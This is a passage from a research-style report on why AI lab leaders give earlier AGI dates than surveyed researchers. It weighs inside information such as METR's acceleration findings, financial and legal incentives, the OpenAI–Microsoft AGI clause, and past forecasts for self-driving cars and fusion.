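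METR's main finding is the best evidence that inside information matters. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks that AI's own help with the research caused most of the speed-up. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So when well-informed outsiders saw the inside evidence, they moved towards the executives' view.

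### How long the lead lasts

The table estimates how long insiders knew each piece of information before outsiders did. The first two rows use Buck's figures for OpenAI from his post on working inside an AI company.

| What insiders had | When the public got it | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after its main training | On release | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | On release | About 10 months |
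| Anthropic's poll of staff productivity, March 2026 | June 2026 | About 3 months |
| August value of the R&D Automation Index | 17 September 2026 | About 1 month |
| An Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months |
| Faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | Up to 13 months |

The last lead is an upper limit, because nobody could have recognised the acceleration in its first weeks. A typical lead is probably about six months, and ten months is long.

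Some knowledge stays private for much longer. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements to narrow the gap in public evidence.

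But Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions, and a forecaster who trusts METR can update on those.

### Whether months can explain years

Suppose that insiders see exactly six months ahead and that everyone reasons alike. Outsiders will then give today's insider date in six months' time, so the gap between the two groups should equal the distance that the outsiders' date moves in six months. The researcher surveys show how far that might be:

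- at the pace between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (about 13 years in 15 months), five years
- at the pace between the 2023 and 2024 surveys (five years in 14 months), two years

With a ten-month lead, the figures are about nine years and three and a half years. A gap of a decade therefore requires both a very long lead and a shift in opinion as large as the one after ChatGPT.

If lab secrets explained the gap, it would also have to close as those secrets came out. In October 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Even if labs were ten months ahead of the public, anything he had seen by then would have been public by August 2025. LEAP's experts answered at least eight months after that, and they still put AGI at 2050. Labs had newer secrets by then, but those could sustain a gap of two decades only if each new batch surprised outsiders as much as the last, always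 in the same direction, and outsiders kept failing to notice the pattern.

Information about the *speed* of progress can have a larger effect, because it changes the whole wait. ESPAI's researchers put HLMI at 2042, which is about 15 years from now. If they assumed that AI would improve at its old pace, and a faster pace shortens the wait in proportion, their date becomes:

- with no acceleration: 2042
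- with progress 1.7 times as fast: 2026.9 + 15/1.7 ≈ 2036
- with progress 1.9 times as fast: 2026.9 + 15/1.9 ≈ 2035

The 1.7 estimate comes from a document that Anthropic had already published with one of its Haiku models, and thezvi notes that including the latest unreleased models raises it to 1.9. Learning about the unreleased models would bring the expected AGI date only about a year closer for someone who had accepted the public estimate, but could bring it seven years closer for someone who thought progress hadn't sped up at all, which is a defensible reading of the public models alone.

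Seven years would close most of the eight-year gap that remains between the lab leaders and ESPAI after their milestones are matched. But the calculation favors the private-information explanation because it assumes that the acceleration lasts, that the researchers hadn't already allowed for one, and that robots improve as quickly as software. METR also cautions that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks.

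METR puts the start of the acceleration in October 2025, but the executives were giving early AGI dates well before then, so the acceleration can't have been their original reason.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Each anonymous interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would handle such systems, and what the risks were.

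The two main groups differed most over how AI research would become automated. Most of the frontier-lab staff thought steady improvement would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. The former lab staff had mixed views.

The participants' reasons for the split only partly involve secrets. One former lab researcher stressed having watched objections prove false year after year, which depends more on memory than on confidential data. Others pointed to selection, saying that committed believers tend to leave universities for labs. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said a colleague who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that labs need to impress investors.

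One frontier-lab researcher planned around a public measurement, METR's estimate of the length of task AI can complete. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling about every four months and that reaching 40-hour tasks might take five more doublings, or 20 months, which would be about May 2027. At that rate, AI would have reached tasks of about five hours by May 2026. By then METR had already measured a Mythos model at 16 hours or more, so progress was faster than the researcher had assumed.

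Some academics also expected important milestones soon. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

The interviews can't show how common any of these views are, because the sample was small and not random. Suppose five of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If lab staff and academics in general held identical views, chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in three. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, and people who agree to an hour's conversation about intelligence explosions probably take the idea more seriously than those who don't. Field coded the themes alone, and an AI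 model sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

The interviewers also didn't ask what year AGI would arrive. Two people could both see a clear path to it and still disagree by ten years about how long it will take.

Even so, the interviews are useful evidence about private information because the lab staff were already more confident than the academics before the acceleration that METR measured had begun. The staff also spoke anonymously, so they had little reason to repeat their employers' public line.

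### Insiders with little to gain

Former staff can speak more freely than current staff, and anything secret that they learnt becomes public within a year or so. Three well-known people who left the labs in 2023 or 2024 have given dates since:

| Former insider | Left | Milestone | Date | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
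| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI, 2024 | AGI | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | AGI | 2030–2045 | August 2025 |

Only Kokotajlo, who risked his shares to speak freely, gives a date close to those the executives give. He and Karpathy saw much of the same confidential work at OpenAI and drew very different conclusions, although they may have known about different projects.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, according to NDTV. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation suggests that some insiders' alarm is sincere, but we can't infer from his accusation when he expects AGI.

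METR's staff are perhaps the best-placed observers. They have seen inside Anthropic, and their organisation is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though the companies give it free access to their models. Nikola Jurkovic of METR already gave one of the earliest dates on the FutureSearch chart. So did Greenblatt, even though he expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR found, so his early date can't have rested on secret signs of a speed-up.

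METR's own staff, however, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup when METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents overall estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects that its staff were remembering earlier findings that people overrate how much AI helps them.

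Eli Lifland revised his forecast by three years after METR's November report, which gives a rough measure of how far inside information should move a forecast. He was already a full-time forecaster, so a professor who pays little attention to the labs might reasonably move further. But the report alone wouldn't justify either of them moving from 2050 to 2028.

### Doubts inside the labs

Insiders don't always see faster progress than outsiders. Mark Zuckerberg, who has access to Meta's unreleased models, has said that AI agents advanced more slowly than he expected. In September 2026 Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

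Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the doubling threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in a safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

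Anthropic reversed its conclusion within about two months, although it had better access to the facts than anyone else. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure what to make of it. If people who see the same confidential data can disagree, secrecy can't be the only reason outsiders disagree with lab staff.

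Some inside evidence is also weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

Everyday experience at a lab may mislead people too. In the March 2026 poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By autumn, staff using the best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

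Both figures can be right if staff work is only part of improving a model. If half the time is staff work and half is waiting for experiments, making the staff 12 times faster cuts the total to 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.8. But METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, so staff are probably also overestimating their own gains. Someone who feels 12 times as productive could easily expect AGI too soon.

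### Milestones that outsiders dated too late

Outsiders have made large errors in the other direction. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that AI would win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years later than it did, and superforecasters predicted ten years later. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

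LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress again in late 2025. Between 20 November and 20 December, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute had published the forecasts. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

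Anyone who had seen GPT-5.2's LiveCodeBench score before the survey closed could have dated the 33% mark five years earlier than the median expert did. The tournament's forecasters, by contrast, underestimated how far a public trend would go in three years. They weren't missing private information, because no lab in 2022 had a system close to an Olympiad gold medal. Insiders who expected faster progress at the time could have been right using only public information.

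## Incentives behind public dates

Lab secrets can explain only part of why executives give early AGI dates. Money and influence may explain some of the rest. But researchers and forecasters also have interests that may affect their dates.

### Who gains from which date

Investors are the most obvious audience for an executive's date. Suppose AGI will be worth $10 trillion to the company that builds it, on the day it arrives, and investors discount future money by 10% a year. In 2026 the prize is then worth:

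- if AGI arrives in 2029: 10 / 1.1³ ≈ $7.5 trillion
- if AGI arrives in 2042: 10 / 1.1¹⁶ ≈ $2.2 trillion

An executive more than triples the value of the prize by persuading investors to accept a typical lab leader's AGI date instead of the surveyed researchers' date. If he privately expects AGI in 2030 but says 2028, the prize grows by only 21%, and he will look wrong two years sooner. Fundraising therefore gives executives a strong reason to deny that AGI is decades away, but only a weak reason to bring their own dates forward by a year or two.

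The labs need investors to expect rapid growth. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That is more than 110 times its revenue in 2025. But the company isn't short of cash. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

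Early dates can also bring in customers. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and an employer who believes him has a reason to start buying AI now. Warnings can attract customers too. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so Anthropic's focus on safety helps its sales.

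Influence over law is another incentive. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes his campaign against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. If powerful AI arrives in 2026 or 2027, a moratorium lasting until 2035 would cover its arrival and the eight or nine years after it. The same moratorium matters much less to someone who expects AGI in 2060. But people who give early dates can still disagree about policy. Amodei also wants the United States to restrict chip exports to China, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who now says AGI has arrived, publicly rebuked him for it.

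Academics may gain more from predicting late dates. One interviewee in the study by Field and colleagues said that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a professor look like a crackpot. This pressure should matter less in ESPAI, because AI Impacts anonymises the answers it publishes. Researchers working on alternatives to large language models would also benefit if the current approach stalled, since grants and students would then move to them. Yann LeCun, who now runs his own company, may attract investors by doubting language models, just as Sam Altman's confidence in the technology attracts investors to OpenAI.

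Metaculus rewards forecasters with points, but points for a question about AGI may take decades to arrive, which could make dates too early. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2036 and cares only about the points she will have earned by then. Only the probability she puts before 2036 can earn her points in time, so her best strategy is to put all of it there. Her published median then falls on the date by which she really sees a 15% chance of AGI. Few forecasters are likely to be this single-minded, and nobody seems to have measured how common such behavior is. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking accuracy, so Metaculus can't easily correct for any such bias.

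### The hype argument and its replies

Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo. 80,000 Hours describes the heads of AI companies as a group that "wants to hype their own work and raise funding", though it thinks outsiders should still give their views some weight. Some of Amodei's rivals instead accuse him of being a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition.

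An executive who exaggerates to raise money wants investors to expect AGI soon and welcome it, while one who exaggerates to win favourable laws wants politicians to fear it. The same early date can serve both purposes, which makes the hype argument hard to refute. The critics have interests of their own. Benioff, for example, sells office software, much of which general AI could make unnecessary.

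Defenders of the executives reply that early dates hurt their companies. Anyone who tells a government that AGI is two years away gives it a reason to regulate the industry now. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks to Anthropic. A company makes nationalisation more likely if it convinces officials that it is about to build something more powerful than most states.

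Executives also risk embarrassment when a date passes, but this seems to do them little harm. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, which did not happen. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in a public share sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The missed date did not put investors off, though this isn't a pure test because SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses.

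Legal risk is a more serious deterrent. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not forecasts in a company's first sale of shares. Quiet-period rules also require executives to be careful about what they say in public before such a sale. Anthropic cited these rules when it declined to comment on its prospectus for the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

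Some leaders gave early AGI dates before they had an AI company to finance, which is the best objection to explaining those dates by financial incentives. Shane Legg wrote on his personal blog in 2009 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and he co-founded DeepMind the following year. Musk gave his 2029 date in 2022, before he started xAI, although he already had a commercial interest in optimism about AI through Tesla's self-driving cars. Legg's case supports the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, because his forecast came before his company. It doesn't show that he would have kept the same date for so long without the company.

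### Dates and deals

If executives time their predictions to help raise money, the predictions should cluster around funding rounds and share sales. The table lists eight statements alongside what each speaker's company was doing at the time.

| When | Who | Prediction | What the company was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis | AGI as a 20-year project, by his later account | Starting up as DeepMind |
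| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight" | Spending billions on a division to build it |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman | "Legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 | Agreeing new terms with Microsoft |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | Powerful AI possibly within one to two years | Raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | About to merge xAI into SpaceX, on 2 February |
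| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | No comparable deal |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | AI able to design its successors by March 2028 | Filing confidentially to sell shares to the public |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Within 6 to 12 months, AI able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | Showing investors a draft prospectus |

Six of the eight statements came close to the founding of a company, a major deal or a fundraising. This is weak evidence of a motive, because these companies make deals so often. Suppose a lab has five funding rounds, filings or large contracts a year, and a statement counts as close to one if it came in the two months before. If those periods don't overlap, they cover ten months of the year, so a statement made on a random day would fall into one 83% of the time. We should then expect nearly seven of the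 eight to do so by chance.

The dates Amodei gave are more useful evidence than when he gave them. If he skewed them to raise money, they should have become earlier as the stakes grew. Big Technology put Anthropic's value at $61 billion in mid-2025, and Semafor reported that a new funding round valued it at $300 billion by December. In January 2025 Amodei had named 2026 or 2027, and in January 2026 he said powerful AI was possibly one to two years away. His date moved about a year later while the company's value grew fivefold. He told Big Technology that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. This fits the record, since he became more outspoken without giving earlier dates.

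This test would not detect a constant bias, however. An executive who always named a date three years too early, in good years and bad, would get the same result as Amodei.

The incentives explanation can't be tested on Zuckerberg, because he gave no year. Hassabis gave the least dramatic date when he had no deal to close, which fits the explanation. But Google could afford to pay for DeepMind whatever he said. Even Google has since announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI by early June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If Hassabis's date now moves earlier without an obvious technical reason, the critics' case will be stronger.

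### What each audience hears

Amodei gave similar dates to different audiences in early 2025. In January he named 2026 or 2027 to business leaders at Davos. In February, in a statement on a government summit in Paris, he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". In March, Anthropic named late 2026 or 2027 in written recommendations to the White House. He was more cautious with governments than at Davos. If he were deliberately shading his dates to win regulation, we would expect him to be less cautious with governments.

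Companies tell investors something quite different in a legal document called an S-1. A company must file this registration statement before it first sells shares to the American public, and it lists the risks to the business. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. It spent 93 of 335 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had spent about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

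Anthropic warns investors in the S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might develop faster than it can evaluate them. The most widely quoted warnings don't include a year. Nolan reports that Amodei is far more specific in interviews, where he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

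Musk is also more cautious with investors than in public. He has promoted data centres in orbit, but SpaceX wrote in its S-1 that its plans for them "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). In the same filing, SpaceX claimed a potential AI market of $26.5 trillion, 93% of the total market for all its businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market*. But SpaceX tells investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) not to rely too much on estimates of market size.

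These differences don't show that executives privately doubt what they say in interviews, since even a chief executive who was completely sure of his date would sign a cautious filing. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so their lawyers have a strong reason to list whatever could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News for its article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

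In November 2026, Anthropic judged in a safety document that its newest model had not met its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about the whole company, but investors got the more exciting one. The claim to investors also commits Anthropic to treating its own research as more dangerous, which a company interested only in its share price might have preferred to avoid.

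### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI had a contractual reason to want AGI early. Microsoft, its largest early investor, received rights to use OpenAI's technology, but those rights would end once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through OpenAI's own announcements and press reports. The reward for declaring AGI changed at each stage:

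| Date | Terms | What OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft licenses only "pre-AGI technologies" | Microsoft loses its commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported December 2024 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Nothing until the systems could make those profits |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify a declaration | An earlier end to Microsoft's exclusivity and to its rights to OpenAI's research methods |
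| April 2026 | Payments and licences run to fixed dates | Nothing |

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's only published definition of AGI was the one in its charter, "most economically valuable work", which is vague enough to argue about. The party that gained from declaring AGI would also have interpreted the definition. The profit test solved this problem by measuring profit rather than intelligence. A system could outperform every scientist and still fail the test if nobody could make $100 billion from it.

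The October 2025 terms brought back a judgement about AGI, but gave it to a panel instead of OpenAI. OpenAI would also gain less from a later verification, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would run out after 2030 in any case. Verification at the end of 2027 would have ended those rights three years early, and verification at the end of 2029 only one year early.

Microsoft had the opposite incentive. It stood to lose from the kind of self-declared AGI milestone that its CEO, Satya Nadella, complained about. His preferred test, a world economy growing at 10% a year, would have protected Microsoft's rights for a very long time.

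The clause rewarded OpenAI only for declaring AGI, but predicting that it was near could still have helped OpenAI in negotiations. The sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the less its remaining rights were worth to it, and the more it might have conceded to replace them with fixed dates. This is speculation, since neither company has published its negotiations.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder in OpenAI, so both companies benefit if investors believe AGI is near.

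If the clause had been encouraging early dates, OpenAI's dates should have become later after it ended in April 2026. This is a rough test, but in June OpenAI's date for automating AI research was still 2028. OpenAI's leaders also claimed to have reached AGI, or nearly reached it, both before and after the clause ended. Altman told Forbes in February 2026 that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", though he later called this a "spiritual" statement. An expert panel would have had to verify any formal declaration at that point, so his remark gained OpenAI nothing under the contract. Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there" in September, five months after the clause ended, but by then OpenAI had released Astra and was facing a possible share sale, either of which may have influenced him.

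### September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk supported him. They or their companies had given some of the earliest AGI dates on record that same month or a few months earlier. As part of this campaign, Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

On a sincere reading, the early date is the reason for requesting a joint slowdown. Someone who believes that dangerous AI is a year away and that rivals will build it anyway should want everyone to slow down together, because stopping alone would give the lead to a competitor who might be less careful.

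Self-interest would also explain the same behaviour. A joint slowdown would preserve the current ranking, cut every company's spending on the race and make the leaders look responsible just before they sell shares. A company that asks for one loses nothing if the others refuse. The labs might also get to write the rules. A Los Angeles Times columnist considers the regulation proposed by the big AI companies close to self-regulation. thezvi reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down alone, and that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

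The things lab leaders gave up are better evidence of their sincerity than the things they asked for. At the end of September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company wouldn't go ahead with its share sale while safety risks were growing. Both decisions were costly, and Gary Marcus's description of the labs' warnings as "pre-IPO marketing" doesn't fit a company that is putting off its IPO. But releasing a model that fails safety tests exposes its maker to lawsuits, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale.

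The risk warnings might also frighten investors away. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research said that ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path". But the warnings could attract investors who take the danger as proof of how powerful the product is, and a $2 trillion valuation suggests that many do.

### What would tell sincerity from self-interest

Sarma and colleagues regard investments as informed bets by people who lose money if they are wrong. Anthropic, for example, has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of the contracts can't be cancelled, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that thezvi quotes. Its leaders would be reckless to sign them if they privately expected AI to stall.

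But the contracts are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. That would already cover the contracts but leave little for other expenses. Signing them makes sense if businesses keep buying more AI, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

No study seems to have measured how much incentives change the AGI dates people state. To measure this, researchers could ask lab staff for the year by which they see a 50% chance of AGI, using one definition. They would tell a random half that their answers will appear under their names, and the other half that nobody, including their employer, will ever see individual answers. Any difference between the halves beyond chance would come from what people want others to believe. If staff disagree about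 dates half as much as the toy model's researchers do, about 50 people in each half would be enough to detect whether attaching names shortens the stated wait for AGI by a quarter.

That experiment would catch deliberate shading but miss people who have sincerely come to believe what benefits them financially. Testing for that requires a change in their financial stake, such as when staff who hold most of their wealth in company shares sell them. Researchers could ask these staff for dates before a share sale and a year afterwards, then compare the changes between those who sold and those who kept their shares. If the sellers' dates moved later and the others' didn't, money had probably been affecting their beliefs. But the people who choose to sell may already have lost confidence, so the researchers would also need to know why each person sold.

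Neither design works for chief executives, because there are too few of them and everyone knows who they are. Before a funding round, each could instead give a neutral body a sealed note with a date, a definition and a probability. Comparing the notes a few years later with the dates the executives gave investors would show whether they believed those dates.

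## Builders' forecasts for self-driving cars, fusion and other technologies

Most of the lab leaders' AGI dates are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. But builders of other technologies have been predicting dates for more than a century, and many of those dates have passed. Their record can show whether builders usually expect a technology sooner than outsiders do, and how far off the builders' forecasts tend to be.

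### Self-driving cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Other companies soon made their own promises. AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while* lists promises by GM and Ford, and Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* cites one by John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft.

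| When | Who | Promise | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in one | 2017 | Public rides began in a suburb of Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Full autonomy | 2018 | Not yet |
| 2016 | nuTonomy, a start-up | Driverless taxis in ten cities | 2020 | Waymo reached ten in 2026 |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford gave up; other companies' cars began paid rides in 2026 |
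| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | Not yet |
| 2018 | GM | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels | 2019 | GM closed its driverless division, Cruise, in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company | Enough cars for up to a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 71,000 paid trips a day in 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million driverless taxis | 2020 | Texas had authorised 811 by October 2026 |

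Musk made by far the most predictions. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years, and in June 2016 he expected it in under two. In November 2018 he expected it "next year". In 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 he expected it by December of the same year. Tesla investors sued in 2023, alleging that his statements about autonomy had misled them. A judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

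Some builders were more careful. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere.

Outsiders mostly expected a longer wait than builders did, and some greatly overestimated it. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles under human supervision. In 2016 Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, didn't expect a car that could drive in every situation until 2075.

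Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published forecasts in January 2018. He did not expect a driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021, even one with fixed pick-up points, or such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his forecasts had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. However, a forecast of "not before 2021" is wrong only if the technology arrives earlier, so it is much easier to get right than a forecast of a specific date.

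### How late the cars are

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, and it now serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Tesla runs cars without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. If Waymo keeps growing tenfold every two years, it will reach a million trips a day in about 2028 or 2029, six or seven years later than it forecast.

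Waymo stopped all freeway rides in November 2026, after California found that the company's cars kept driving into construction zones, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had offered these rides in only five areas, and quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman saying that losing freeways makes it hard to serve airports.

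People also help the cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes remote staff who answer passengers' calls and can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

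Whether the technology is late depends on which of these facts one counts. The table applies several definitions to Brin's five-year promise from 2012.

| Definition | Year reached | Actual wait divided by promised wait |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger rides alone on public roads in a car without a driver | 2015 | 0.6 |
| Anyone in one suburb can hail such a car | 2020 | 1.6 |
| Driverless taxis serve ten American cities | 2026 | 2.8 |
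| The cars never need remote human help | Not yet | More than 2.8 |
| People can buy a car that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | More than 2.8 |

Brin's forecast was two years too late on the loosest definition and at least nine years too early on the strictest. His words about "ordinary people" fit the 2020 service best. But Brooks points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a car a family could own, and that people now use the term for a taxi service. The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now* forecasts that sales to the public will come well after taxis.

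Sceptics can redefine a milestone too. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off at arbitrary places before 2032. He still counts this forecast as open, though Waymo's passengers choose their own destinations within its service areas. For his 50-city forecast, he relaxed his definition to include cars with remote human help. Under that definition, his 2032 forecast would probably have failed already.

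### Fusion

Fusion power plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might supply the grid 20 to 30 years after that, in the 1990s or by 2003 at the latest, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (2018). A conference panel in 1986 put fusion power 25 to 30 years away, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, but no fusion plant supplies any grid today.

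Official plans for fusion were just as hopeful. In 1976 the American government drew up several with different budgets. The most expensive promised a demonstration reactor by 1990, and a moderate one promised it by 2005. The planners described a level of spending at which practical fusion might never arrive, and actual spending later fell below it. In 1980 Congress set a goal of a demonstration plant around 2000 but didn't provide the money to build one. Fusion researchers can therefore reasonably say that their forecasts depended on funding they didn't get.

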